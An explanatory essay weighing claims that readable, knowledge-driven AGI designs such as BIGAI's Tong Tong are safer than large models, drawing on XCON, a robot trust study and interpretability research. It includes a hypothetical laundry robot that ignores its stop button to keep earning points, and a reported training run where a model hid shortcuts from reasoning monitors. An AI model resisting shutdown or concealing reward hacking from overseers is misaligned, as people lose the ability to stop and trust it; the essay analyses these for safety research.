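# Claims that interpretable, knowledge-driven AGI designs are inherently safer than large models

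## What is claimed, by whom, and what "controllable" means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that equals people across most mental tasks. Most companies that want to build it train ever larger neural networks on ever more data. Several prominent Chinese scientists doubt that this approach will produce AGI, and some of them also argue that their own designs would be safer. In these designs, people write down part of what the system knows, how causes lead to effects, and what goals the system should pursue. They argue that this would make the system easier to understand and therefore easier to control. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), makes this case most forcefully. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University argues it more cautiously, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences reaches a related view from the study of the brain.

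The doubt about scaling and the claim about safety are separate. A design might be a better way to reach AGI and also more dangerous, or it might be harmless because it never reaches AGI.

### Two ways to fold a shirt

A large model is a neural network with billions or more learned numbers, called parameters. According to *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), engineers train language models on terabytes of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Training adjusts the parameters to improve these predictions. Engineers don't enter grammar rules or facts by hand, and what the network learns is spread across its parameters. Many current models also handle images, sound and video, and some control robots.

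Suppose a household robot has to fold a shirt. In the large-model version, engineers train a network on many videos of people handling things, then on a smaller set of recorded folds. The network takes in a camera image and outputs arm movements. No part of it is labeled "sleeve". If the robot keeps crumpling collars, engineers usually collect more examples of collars and train the network again.

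*AI创新加速落地 硬核成果重构产业生态* (Zheng and Yang, 2026), a newspaper report from a Beijing technology forum, describes a demonstration of such robots by Zhu Jun, a Tsinghua professor and the founder of Shengshu. The company uses a world model, a network that learns how scenes change over time, to help robots play board games and fold clothes. Zhu Jun described the training data as a pyramid, with internet video at the bottom, first-person recordings of people handling objects in the middle, and examples labelled for particular tasks at the top.

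In a knowledge-driven design for the same job, a programmer first writes down that a shirt has a body, a collar and two sleeves, and that folding a sleeve inwards makes the shirt narrower. The programmer also writes a value function, a formula that scores outcomes, which gives a flat rectangle a high score, a creased heap a low one and a torn shirt a very low one. A planning program then searches for the series of folds with the best score. If the robot crumples collars, the programmer can look for the faulty rule and change it. But the robot can't fold a poncho that nobody has described, and it still needs a way to find the sleeve in the camera image, which these days is usually a neural network.

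Zhang, Zhu and Su (2020), in *迈向第三代人工智能* ("Toward third-generation AI"), give a fair account of the appeal and limits of written knowledge. Symbols combine into larger expressions, and each has a meaning that a person can look up, so people can follow the reasoning. But existing methods work only where the information is complete and the surroundings are orderly. People also have to enter most of the knowledge by hand, and Zhang, Zhu and Su compare building a usable store of common sense to the Manhattan Project. Their main example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Its makers drew rules from 700,000 master games, but they also tuned 6,000 parameters in the formula that scored positions, so even this classic knowledge-driven system had a part that nobody could read as rules.

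### The programs and their state of development

Zhu Songchun spent 28 years in the United States, first as a student and later as a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, and elsewhere, before returning to China in 2020 to found BIGAI. According to CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, the institute has state backing and has recruited some 30 leading scientists educated at American and British universities. Zhu told high-level state bodies that the project was on a par with "two bombs, one satellite", China's Cold War program to build nuclear weapons and reach orbit. BIGAI has chosen not to compete to build the largest language models. Its slogan, "small data, big task", describes the reverse of how those models learn, since they use trillions of words to learn the small task of predicting the next one.

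The theory behind the work is the CUV framework, which BIGAI outlines in *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破*, its reprint of a feature that the journal *Science* ran in March 2025 with support from BIGAI and Peking University. C is the cognitive architecture, the fixed plan by which an agent perceives, reasons, learns and decides. U is a set of functions for how well the agent understands its surroundings and acts in them. V is a set of value functions, which supply its motives. The framework represents any agent as a point in the space spanned by C, U and V, and Zhu's team describes learning in the same terms.

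BIGAI's July brochure, *迈向通用人工智能* (2026), defines U a little differently, as the states and regularities of the physical world and of society. It also states that V, which BIGAI calls the "heart", must drive U, the "reason". In the laundry example, U would hold how cloth falls and what a shirt's owner expects, and V would rank a tidy room above an untidy one. The heap on the chair lowers the score, so the agent gives itself the task of folding without being told to. Zhu told Yuan (2025), in *Song-Chun Zhu*, that general AI must be able to find its own tasks and must decide by its values instead of being "passively driven by data".

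The institute's main demonstration is Tong Tong, an agent in the form of a small girl who lives in a simulated world. BIGAI first showed her in 2024, and in the 2025 *Science* feature she looks three or four years old. BIGAI launched version 3.0 on 29 March 2026, which He (2026) covered in *全球首个通用智能人“通通”3.0版亮相* for the newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*. Tong Tong trains in an "AI town" with more than a hundred detailed interiors and an outdoor city, and she can also learn from texts and videos she finds through a search engine. The team says she has the mental level of a child of five or six.

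The people who built her gave her that rating. The team also builds scales for such ratings. *人类智能启发的通用人工智能发展阶段测试* (Peng, He and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Zhu, rates AI systems by the age of the child they match and finds large models well behind children. An age on such a scale may be a poor guide to performance on other tasks, since large models that fail a toddler's task have solved mathematical problems that professionals had failed to solve for decades.

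Tong Tong does not run purely on written rules either. BIGAI describes her as a closed loop of neural networks, probabilistic reasoning and symbolic logic. Other work at the institute relies more on learning. In March 2026 it presented OmniXtreme, a controller that enables humanoid robots to do backflips and martial-arts kicks. According to Beijing Municipal Government's *Capable of Thomas Flares and Dozens of 'Dynamic Movements'* (2026), the robots learn these moves in two stages. Zhu has also extended the program from single agents to simulated societies. PKU-Wuhan Institute for Artificial Intelligence's *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破* (2025) describes a virtual copy of 200 square miles of Wuhan, with simulated households and firms.

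Zhang Bo's program is older. Xinhua's *Chinese university aims to bring trust, resilience to next-generation AI* (2019) reported its public launch at Tsinghua in May 2019. In Zhang's scheme, first-generation AI ran on knowledge that researchers wrote down, and second-generation AI learns from data. The second is more capable, but people cannot explain its decisions or predict when it will fail. Third-generation AI would combine the two, and Zhang and colleagues sketch two designs for doing so. Their 2020 paper is a research agenda with partial experiments and presents no single finished agent. Its second author is Zhu Jun, also associated with the clothes-folding robot, who told his audience in 2026 that world models need scalable architectures and large amounts of data. Zhu, a founder of the program, now puts a good deal of work into the data-driven side.

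Zeng Yi, who heads a laboratory for brain-inspired AI in Beijing, builds his platform from spiking neural networks, whose units send timed pulses much as nerve cells do. Hannas and colleagues quote his team as saying that only AI that mirrors the structure of the brain and its evolution can be "truly meaningful and beneficial to humans". This argument also infers that an AI will be good from the kind of design it has, but it doesn't depend on the design being readable, since a faithful copy of a brain might be as hard to read as a brain. Zeng is not optimistic about AI in general. When Shen (2023) interviewed him for the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Bao*, he had just signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause on models stronger than GPT-4, and he thought six months was too short.

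### The argument in four premises

The pieces of the safety argument lie scattered over interviews, brochures and papers. In order, they come to this:

1. Readable structure lets people predict and correct a system.
2. Causal models let a system foresee what its actions will do.
3. Built-in values make a system act well without guardrails imposed from outside.
4. Large models lack readable structure, causal models and values of their own.

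On this view, a knowledge-driven system is safer than a large model because of its design rather than anything its makers add later.

In the *Science* feature that BIGAI reprints, Zhu says that if people can represent an agent's architecture explicitly and understand how it works, "we will be better equipped to control them". This is a weaker claim than the conclusion it has to support, that such designs are inherently safer. The claims at the launch of Tong Tong 3.0 went further. Wu Yu, an engineer at BIGAI, told the reporter He that the agent displays its reasoning from start to finish, so that people can explain and trace each decision, and that this avoids "at the root" the hallucinations (confident false statements) of large models. That news report gives no error rate for either kind of system.

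The premise about causal models is the least developed as an argument for safety. BIGAI calls Tong Tong the first AGI prototype driven by value and causality, and lists causality among the foundations that its safety laboratory studies. Readers must largely work out for themselves how foresight would make an agent safe. Presumably, an agent that knows what bleach does to a red shirt will not pour it on. That holds only if the agent wants to preserve the shirt, since the same knowledge would be just as useful to an agent that wanted to ruin it. The premise about causal models therefore depends on the premise about values.

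In a 2023 interview, translated in part by Hannas and colleagues, Zhu attributes the public's fear of AI to distrust of large models. He divides trust into two levels: people must trust a system's ability, and they must recognise its values. He adds that the core of trust between people is "value identity". Whether a formula can hold such values, and whose values they would be, are separate questions.

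In the same translations, Zhu says that large models are "inherently uninterpretable", may leak data, have no cognitive architecture, and cannot reason causally or mathematically. The claim about mathematics is out of date, since by late 2026 large models were producing proofs that working mathematicians study. In the claim about interpretability, the word "inherently" matters. If large models are only hard to interpret at present, the advantage of a readable design shrinks with every improvement in the tools for looking inside networks, and safety no longer follows from the kind of design. Similarly, Tong Tong may be easy to oversee because of her architecture, or because she has the abilities of a small child in a simulated town. Finding out which would require a much more capable agent of the same design.

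### A strong form and a weak form

Zhu argues the strong form of the claim, that large models are opaque by nature and that an agent needs values at its core both to be general and to be trustworthy.

Zhang and colleagues make a much weaker claim. They describe safe, trustworthy, reliable and extensible AI as an aim, and combining knowledge with data as necessary to reach it. They write that a successful combination might cure the opacity and fragility of present systems "at the root", but they list problems that researchers would have to solve first. They also think people can reduce opacity inside a neural network. Their own attempts include a tool that visualizes what a network's layers respond to, a method that finds the small part of a network that decides a given case, and an extra training term that ties the network's features to topics people can name. These attempts would make no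 sense if networks were uninterpretable by nature. The weaker claim is easier to accept, but it does not show that any existing knowledge-driven system is safer than a large model.

Much of what English-speaking readers know about these views comes from a report by Hannas and colleagues, which CSET published in January 2025. They collected public statements by leading Chinese scientists, then searched for papers on general AI and language models published since 2021 with mainly Chinese authors. They found 78 papers, dropped 15 as off topic, reviewed the other 63 and picked 24 as examples of work on the weaknesses of large models, most of them from institutes in Beijing.

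The criticism in the report is overwhelmingly about ability. Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu, complains that large models are inefficient and have a poor grasp of the physical world. Zheng Qinghua, the president of Tongji University, says that they use too much data and computing power, forget what they have learned, reason weakly and fail to detect their own errors. Many of the critics want to supplement large models rather than abandon them. Tang Jie, who builds such models himself, expects scaling to keep producing gains for a long time but thinks that human-level AI also needs a body in the world. The report therefore documents widespread doubt about scaling, but the belief that the alternatives are safer is, in the report, mainly Zhu's.

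Hannas and colleagues side with the critics. They hold that large models have no core "reasoning engine" and no "moral engine", and they urge the United States to fund other approaches and watch Chinese research more closely. Their evidence about ability is already out of date. In a note, they cite the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles on which people then averaged 80 percent and the best AI systems about 30 percent. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent on the second version of that test, ARC-AGI-2, though the puzzles do not test their claim about morals.

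They then draw three conclusions about Zhu's purpose. First, he needs to build values into the architecture for AI to become general at all. Second, he proposes to replace "largely unworkable" guardrails with an internal requirement to behave well. Third, he eases Chinese rulers' fear that large models will undermine them, because an AI driven by the Party's values would stay within bounds and reinforce state ideology.

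The first of these is close to what Zhu says, but the second overstates it. At a conference in 2023, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asked Zhu how people could keep AGI agents in check. According to BIGAI, Zhu compared the agents to robots, which people first confine in a "cage" and then allow more freedom step by step, once the machines have proved safe and controllable. His answer relied on a guardrail rather than on the agents' good values. BIGAI says its safety laboratory also aims to combine outside supervision with internal mechanisms. So the institute that argues most strongly for built-in values does not rely on them alone in practice, and its position is more sensible than the bare premise.

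The third conclusion, about the Party, is the analysts' own. In the passages they quote, Zhu speaks of human values and of safe use in areas that matter to the economy and people's livelihood, but he does not mention the Party. The inference is plausible because the state funds the institute, Zhu sits on a national political advisory body, and BIGAI describes Chinese values and ethical norms as closer to the final ethics toward which human civilisation is evolving. But it is still a guess about motive, and Hannas and colleagues write only that pragmatism "likely" plays a part in the state's support.

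### Four meanings of "safe" and "controllable"

Part of the disagreement is about words. The Chinese word 安全 means both "safe" and "secure", and 可控, "controllable", is at least as broad. Authors who promise AI that is 安全 and 可控 may mean any of four things.

The first meaning of "controllable" is reliable behaviour. When Zhang and colleagues call deep learning unsafe, they give the example of an image-recognition network that correctly identified a photograph of the Alps with 94.39 percent confidence. After researchers added a pattern of noise too faint for a person to notice, the network identified the mountains as a dog with 99.99 percent confidence. The danger here is an attacker or an unusual input, not a machine that resists its owners.

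"Controllable" can also mean independent of foreign suppliers. Chinese technology policy uses the stock phrase 自主可控, roughly "self-reliant and controllable", for chips and software that no foreign government can cut off. Zhu told Yuan that China should break away from dependence on foreign technology and ideas. BIGAI advertises a processor for AGI with a "natively safe" design but does not specify which kind of safety it means, and the rest of the passage is about energy use.

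"Controllable" can also refer to political control over what a system tells its users. Hannas and colleagues interpret the Chinese government's early concern with 安全 in language models as partly about this kind of control, since a model whose inner workings nobody can understand is also hard to censor.

The last meaning is the one that matters for loss of control. In this sense, a system is controllable if people can correct and stop it, including when it is pursuing something they do not want.

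A machine can pass on the first three counts and fail on the fourth. Imagine a laundry robot with Chinese chips and Chinese software. It has folded ten thousand shirts without a mistake, noise in the camera image does not fool it, and it never utters a forbidden sentence. Its value function awards a point for each folded shirt and nothing for obeying the stop button. The robot mistakes a kitten asleep in the laundry for a jumper, and the owner presses the button. Pausing would lose the robot points, so it carries on. A clumsy robot with imported chips would do better on this count if the owner could unplug it. The first robot's value function may be entirely readable, which would help the owner find the fault but would not make the robot stop.

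Official and academic writing in China has no settled meaning for "controllable". CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua, published a glossary of AI risk terms in December, *人工智能风险相关术语研究（二）* (2025), in which the military lawyer Li Qiang reports that Chinese literature contains no established definition of loss of control for AI. The measures he collects, most of them from the national AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, use "control" in different senses. One aims to keep AI under human control at all times. Another concerns the "controllability" and compliance of generated content, which is a matter of filtering. The framework also refers to losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, where the danger is that a terrorist could get that knowledge from a chatbot.

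Under Li's proposed definition, loss of control occurs when an AI system fails to follow the goals people intended, or when people can no longer effectively oversee it and intervene. The definition is very broad because either condition is enough. For example, a robot that folds shirts inside out meets the first condition, even if its owner can switch it off at any moment. Only the second condition describes the situation that worries Russell.

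CISS also offers two tests from international law for when a state is responsible for an armed group's acts. A state has "overall control" if it organises, coordinates or plans the group's operations as well as paying for, training or equipping it. The stricter test, "effective control", requires the state to have directly ordered the particular acts. Li suggests applying both to AI by analogy. An agent that notices a heap of clothes on a chair and gives itself the task of folding them would usually fail the stricter test by design, because nobody ordered the act. BIGAI considers that independence a mark of general intelligence.

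## Whether readable structure lets people predict and correct a system

Engineers have built systems out of readable parts since the 1970s, and the record of those systems is a test of the first premise, that readable structure lets people predict and correct a system. The most common readable part is the production rule, an if-then statement. The program carries out the actions in the "then" part when all the conditions in the "if" part hold.

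Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, used a well-documented system of this kind to configure orders. Customers could choose from about 420 components, and most orders were unique. Someone had to decide where each part went and check whether the customer had left out anything, such as a cable. McDermott (1980), in *R1*, describes the program that took over this job, which Digital later called XCON. It kept its rules in one memory and the facts about the current order in another, the working memory. On each pass, it found every rule whose conditions matched the facts, chose one and carried out its actions. This changed the facts so that other rules matched, and the program repeated the process. A typical order took about a thousand steps.

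McDermott (1981), in *The Formative Years*, translates one of the rules into English. Roughly, if the current job is to plug modules into a box, the next module connects many terminals but has no panel space yet, and enough slots of the right type are free, then the system should check the panel space. Someone who knows the hardware can judge that rule without knowing how to program.

Correcting the program was just as direct. McDermott ran orders through it and showed the results to Digital's experts. When an expert found a mistake, the expert always ended up describing the situation in which the program had gone wrong and what it should have done, which is almost a rule. In late 1979 six experts checked the program's work on 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Ten concerned finer details than human configurers normally worked out. In his 1980 paper, McDermott called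 refining and extending such a system "quite easy".

### A robot opens a medicine bottle

Zhu Songchun's group often works with another readable structure, the And-Or graph, a tree that breaks a task down. An And-node splits a task into parts that must all happen, while an Or-node lists alternatives with a probability for each. The leaves are single actions such as "twist".

*A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2019, with Zhu as last author) describes a robot that used such a graph to open medicine bottles with safety caps. People wearing a glove with 26 force sensors opened three kinds of bottle, 64 times in all, and a program built the graph from labelled recordings of what they did. The graph is readable even though nobody wrote it by hand; the engineers supplied only the single actions at the bottom.

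A small example in Edmonds, Gao and colleagues' *Supplementary Materials for A tale of two explanations* (2019) lets a reader follow one decision all the way through. The task has four steps: grasp the cap, push or pinch it, twist it, and pull it off. The choice between pushing and pinching is an Or-node, with probability 0.6 for pushing and 0.4 for pinching.

The robot grasps the cap, and sensors in its gripper measure the forces. One neural network translates these forces into an equivalent state of a human hand, and another estimates which action a person would have taken next. A program called a parser then combines those estimates with the probabilities in the graph and scores the sequences that the graph allows. Based on the graph alone, the robot would push, but in this example the estimates from touch favor pinching. Combined, they give "grasp, pinch" a score of 0.119 and "grasp,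 push" 0.060, so the robot pinches. Then it reads its sensors again and works out the next step.

If this cap in fact needed a push, an engineer could see from the log that the graph correctly gave pushing the higher probability, but the touch network's output changed the choice to pinching. The engineer could lower the probability on the "pinch" branch in a few seconds, which would probably make the robot push this cap but would also make it worse at the one bottle that does need pinching. It would be better to fix the touch network, but nobody can read that part of the robot, so the engineer would have to collect more examples and retrain it, as with any neural network.

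People can also use the graph to see what the robot will never do. The robot can produce sequences of actions that no person demonstrated, but, as Edmonds and colleagues point out, it can't discover entirely new actions. An engineer can therefore read the list of leaves and be sure that the robot won't throw the bottle across the room. This assurance may be more useful to an overseer than any explanation of a single choice. But it depends on the robot's inability to learn new actions, so it wouldn't extend to a general agent, which must learn them for itself.

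### Trust is a poor measure of safety

Edmonds and colleagues then asked which parts of the robot made it good at the task and which made people trust it, two questions that people often treat as one.

For the first question, the robot tried five bottles, 31 times each, using the graph alone, the touch network alone, or both. Using both worked best on every bottle. The graph alone did slightly better than touch alone on a bottle with no lock, but touch alone did better on the bottle with the pinch lock, because a camera can't detect how hard a hand is squeezing.

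For the second, 150 people, randomly split into five groups, watched a video of the robot opening a bottle and another of it failing. One group saw only the videos. Three others also saw a panel beside the video showing the robot's plan as it unfolded in the graph, the forces on its gripper, or both. The last group got a short text summary at the end. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they trusted the robot's ability to open a medicine bottle. They then watched a new attempt without any explanation and picked the robot's next action from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time.

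| What people saw | Mean trust (0 to 100) | Next actions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Video only | 71.7 | 48.1% |
| Video and text summary | 70.1 | 59.3% |
| Video and forces | 75.7 | 54.1% |
| Video and plan | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| Video, plan and forces | 82.6 | 64.4% |

The right-hand column supports the premise. People who had seen the plan predicted the robot's actions better, and they made those predictions when the plan was no longer on the screen. They still got more than a third of the actions wrong, even though the robot had only a handful of moves and one job. However, they had watched it only twice beforehand.

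Trust ratings differed by 11 points between people who saw only the videos and people who saw everything. Every group watched the same robot, so its ability can't explain the gap. Showing the forces made no statistically detectable difference to trust, yet touch mattered most for the hardest lock. Edmonds and colleagues conclude that the parts that best earn trust need not be the ones that best perform the task, and they advise robot builders to include both. That advice is sensible for getting people to accept a robot, but anyone judging its safety should be wary of such trust, because a display that reassures people can leave out the part that matters most in difficult cases.

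Trust also did not match understanding in the group that read the text summary. These people predicted the robot better than people who had seen only the videos, but they trusted it no more. The trust question was about whether the robot could do the job, which is the first of Zhu's two levels of trust. It left out the second, whether a machine has acceptable values, and nobody asked whether the robot would let go if told to.

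A later experiment suggests that the boost in trust might not last. Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, found that an explanation affected people's trust in the robot's behavior at first, but the difference disappeared after they had watched several trials. Participants' survey answers also didn't reflect the changes in trust that showed in their behavior. So a rating out of 100 after two videos is weak evidence even about trust. BIGAI promises in its brochures that people can trust its AI because it explains itself. To judge that promise, we need to know how often people correctly predict what the AI will do next.

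### Six thousand readable rules

XCON began with about 250 rules in April 1979. By September it had about 750, and McDermott noticed that the special cases had needed twice as much knowledge as the basic task. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that after seven years XCON had 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. It still did its job satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, and Digital had developed a new rule language, RIME, to write a successor. *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* (Yen, Juang and MacGregor, 1991) calls the maintenance a "nightmare" and explains that one of the main difficulties was that the rules did not make clear what each one was for.

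The way XCON chose between rules helps explain how something "quite easy" became a nightmare in a decade, even though every rule was still readable. If two rules matched and one used all the facts that the other did plus some more, XCON ran the more detailed one, on the assumption that it was meant for the special case. This made the program easy to extend when it was small, because McDermott could handle an exception by adding a rule and leaving the old ones alone. But a new rule could also stop an old one from running, even though nobody had changed the old one.

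The same thing could happen in a laundry. The first rule is to wash wool at 30 degrees. Someone who has trouble with muddy football socks adds a second rule, to wash muddy wool at 60. Then a child drops a good jumper in a puddle, and it shrinks in the wash, even though both rules are readable. To predict this, the person adding the second rule would have had to think of the jumper, and with 6,200 rules there are a great many such cases to think of.

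A system whose behavior depends on 20 yes-or-no conditions can face 2 to the power of 20, or 1,048,576, combinations of them. Checking one per second would take a person 12 days nonstop, and with 30 conditions it would take 34 years. This is the worst case. If the conditions don't affect one another, 20 separate checks are enough, which is why programmers divide large programs into modules. But someone has to show that the conditions don't interact, and reading the rules one at a time doesn't show this. Computers can also check a million cases quickly, and for some explicit agents a mathematical proof can cover all the cases at once.

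XCON's maintainers were still better off than the owner of a neural network would have been, because they could look up any rule that had misfired. The mess also didn't make XCON dangerous, since it only configured computers and its worst possible error was sending a customer the wrong cabinet. Scale is a greater worry for Zhu's program, because an agent with general common sense would need far more knowledge than a system that covered 420 components, and its world would change at least as much as Digital's catalog.

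*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes simulatability from decomposability. A model is simulatable, and so transparent in the strictest sense, if a person can work through every calculation from input to output in a reasonable time. Decomposability is weaker and requires only that each part have a meaning people can grasp. XCON, with 6,200 rules, was at least largely decomposable, but nobody could have simulated it in their head. The safety argument needs something close to simulatability, because predicting a system requires knowing what its parts do together. The argument's supporters usually offer evidence of decomposability instead.

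Lipton concludes that rule-based systems, decision trees and linear models are not "intrinsically interpretable", and that an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also warns that part of a model can mislead even when it seems meaningful. In a model that predicts flu, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immune systems. Someone who saw only that weight might conclude that vaccines cause flu. Researchers who want simulatable models still have to keep them small, so *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which uses Lipton's categories, limits the depth of its decision trees.

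*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best case on the other side. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that for decisions about prison or medical treatment, people should build models that are interpretable from the start instead of attaching explanations to opaque ones. An example in Lipton's paper shows why this matters. A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk because, in the data, they died less often. They did so because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have given these patients low priority. A doctor who could read "asthma lowers the risk" in the model would have objected straight away.

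In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin also proposes that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is about as accurate. She expects that black boxes would rarely pass this test. But the rule is for narrow predictions, where a small readable model may do about as well as a large opaque one. In programming or mathematics, nobody has offered a readable system that comes near the best large models. Lipton and Rudin disagree less than it seems, since Lipton doubts that large models can be readable and Rudin recommends models that people can read. BIGAI wants a readable model of general intelligence, which would be large.

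### Looking inside a neural network

Even if knowledge-driven designs are less readable than they look, large models could still be much less readable. Zhu calls them "inherently uninterpretable", which would mean that no method could make them readable. They are hard to understand by looking at neurons one by one, because in an ordinary network a single neuron responds to many unrelated things and a single concept is spread over many neurons.

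One way around this is circuit tracing, which Anthropic published in 2025. Researchers train a simpler stand-in to reproduce what a finished model's layers do. The stand-in has many more units, called features, but only a few are active at a time, and they often correspond to something people can name. For a given prompt, the researchers calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, and draw the result as a graph. This graph looks a little like the log of the bottle-opening robot, but the robot used its graph to decide what to do, whereas researchers reconstruct this one afterwards and it may be wrong.

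Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) report in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that the method works on commercial models and for a variety of behaviors, but they also list its limitations. It doesn't fully explain attention, the mechanism by which a model picks out which earlier words matter for the next one. The general connections between features are noisy, so researchers have to draw a new graph for every prompt. A related method gave circuits with thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of connections, which are no easier to take in than XCON. Gao and colleagues work at OpenAI and were presenting a competing method, but their criticisms are specific. The need for a new graph each time is the most serious limitation here, because a graph for one prompt may explain one answer, but an overseer needs to know what the model will do with a prompt that nobody has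 tried.

Gao and colleagues instead trained networks to be less tangled from the start. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights (the learned numbers that connect one unit to another) to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron could then connect to just a few others, which discouraged the network from spreading a concept across many neurons.

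They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 small tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of text, depending on which one opened it. For each task they removed as many units as they could, by freezing each at its average value, to find the smallest part of the model that could still do the task. When sparse models and ordinary dense ones predicted code equally well, these parts were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models. The part for quotation marks had 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another detects whether it is single or double, and an attention unit carries this information to the point where the text has to close.

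The researchers' best evidence comes from a task in which the model had to close a list with one square bracket, or with two if the list sat inside another. They found that the model detected opening brackets and averaged that signal over all the text so far, treating a high average as a sign of a nested list. If the model worked this way, a very long list should dilute the average and make it leave out the second bracket. A stray opening bracket in a comment before the list should raise the average and make it add an extra one. Both errors occurred, and long lists caused the same error even in dense models of similar ability.

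Here, people looked inside a neural network that had learned everything from data, worked out how it made a decision, and correctly predicted a mistake it would make on inputs it had not yet seen. Knowledge-driven designs are supposed to make this kind of prediction possible. So it is wrong to call neural networks as a class "inherently uninterpretable", but it is much less clear whether that is also wrong for the large models people actually use.

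These models were tiny, and so were their tasks. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and studied them by hand, which took one researcher about a day per circuit. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't know how to keep them readable beyond some tens of millions of nonzero weights. They say that nobody will build a leading model this way. Even the bracket circuit was hard to isolate. Its six main channels had 283 connections to the rest of the network, and someone who didn't already know what task to look for would probably not have found it.

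As a first step toward interpreting ordinary dense models, researchers trained a sparse model alongside a dense one and added translators between the two. When they changed one readable unit in the sparse model and passed the change through a translator, the dense model became much more likely to close a text with a single quotation mark. In effect, they corrected a dense network through a readable copy. A second attempt, which targeted the punctuation at the end of a line of code, had a weaker effect.

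The more recent *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026) supports the same conclusion. It reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, and the zeros need no explanation. In dense models, including the small Pythia-70m, people mostly can't explain single weights. At the level of single weights, Zhu's description therefore still fits ordinary networks, but it no longer fits every network.

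Gao and colleagues mention a gloomier possibility, that very capable models do complex things in ways that have no simple description. This would not prove Zhu right, because a skill with no simple description has no short list of rules either, and a knowledge-driven system with the same skill would have to contain something just as complicated. Some of the opacity of large models comes from how engineers train them, and better methods can reduce that part. The rest may come from the difficulty of what the models do, and a different design would share it.

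### What the model writes down

An easier way to monitor a large model is to read the reasoning that current models usually write out before they answer. The model uses this text in reaching its answer, but it also does a great deal of computation that never appears in words, and there is no guarantee that the written reasoning is what determined the answer.

Written reasoning is useful for oversight only if developers don't train it to look good. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, which Google published on 13 October 2026, describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Someone who monitored only the text therefore could not have told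 from the drop whether the model was taking fewer shortcuts. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

Explicit systems have a real advantage here. When XCON's log shows that a rule ran, the rule did run and did change the result. No separate process behind the log could have produced the decision on a different basis. The bottle-opening robot's log is just as accurate about the graph and the scores, but it doesn't show why the touch network gave the numbers it did.

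It's less clear whether Tong Tong has the same advantage. An engineer at BIGAI told a reporter that the agent shows its reasoning from start to finish. If the display records the steps that produced the decision, it is a log like XCON's. If one of the agent's neural networks writes a description of what the agent is doing, the display has the same weakness as a large model's written reasoning. Lipton similarly distinguishes transparency from explanations after the fact, and notes that people offer only the second, since they can say why they did something but nobody can read the process in their brains. A simple test would be to change one step in the displayed reasoning and see whether the agent's action changes.

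### Equal ability

Readable structure makes a system safer than a large model only if people can predict and correct it better than they can a large model of equal capability. Comparing systems of unequal capability would not show this, because a weak system, such as a pocket calculator, is easier to predict whatever its design.

None of the experiments above measures this. Edmonds and colleagues compared five ways of presenting the same robot. Gao and colleagues compared networks of equal skill, but both kinds were neural networks. They also counted connections, which they call only a proxy for how well people understand a model. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) reports a test in which people were given formulas and asked what the output would be, but it notes that there is no set method for measuring simulatability. Other researchers have run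 large experiments on how people use interpretable models and explanations of black boxes. *Interpretable Machine Learning* describes some of their results as "nonintuitive", which is a reason to run the experiment rather than assume the result.

A test of this wouldn't be hard to design. It could compare two laundry robots, one knowledge-driven and one built on a large model, that each fold 95 shirts out of 100 correctly. One team of engineers would get a week with the first robot, its rules and its logs, and a similar team would get a week with the second, its written reasoning and the best tools for tracing circuits. Each team would then predict what its robot will do in 200 new situations, including many in which it fails. Finally, each team would repair one fault, and the testers would count how many new faults the repair causes. That count matters because in XCON, the bad rule was easy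 to find, and the difficulty was the side effects of changing it.

It is hard to find two robots that are equally capable but differ in whether people can read their structure. Someone could probably build such a pair for a narrow job such as folding shirts, and Rudin's work suggests that the readable one might well be easier to predict and correct. But people worry about losing control of agents that can write software, do research and act on their own for days. No knowledge-driven agent is that capable, so the comparison can't be made at that level.

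## How knowledge is joined to learned perception, and where the join fails

A rule can be readable and correct and still be applied to the wrong things. Anyone can check that "stop if there is a pedestrian" is a good rule for a car. But a camera produces a grid of numbers, and the car can't apply the rule until its software works out whether those numbers show a pedestrian. In practice nobody can write the procedure for that by hand, so engineers usually train a neural network on examples to do it. The rule then applies to whatever the network has learned to classify as a pedestrian.

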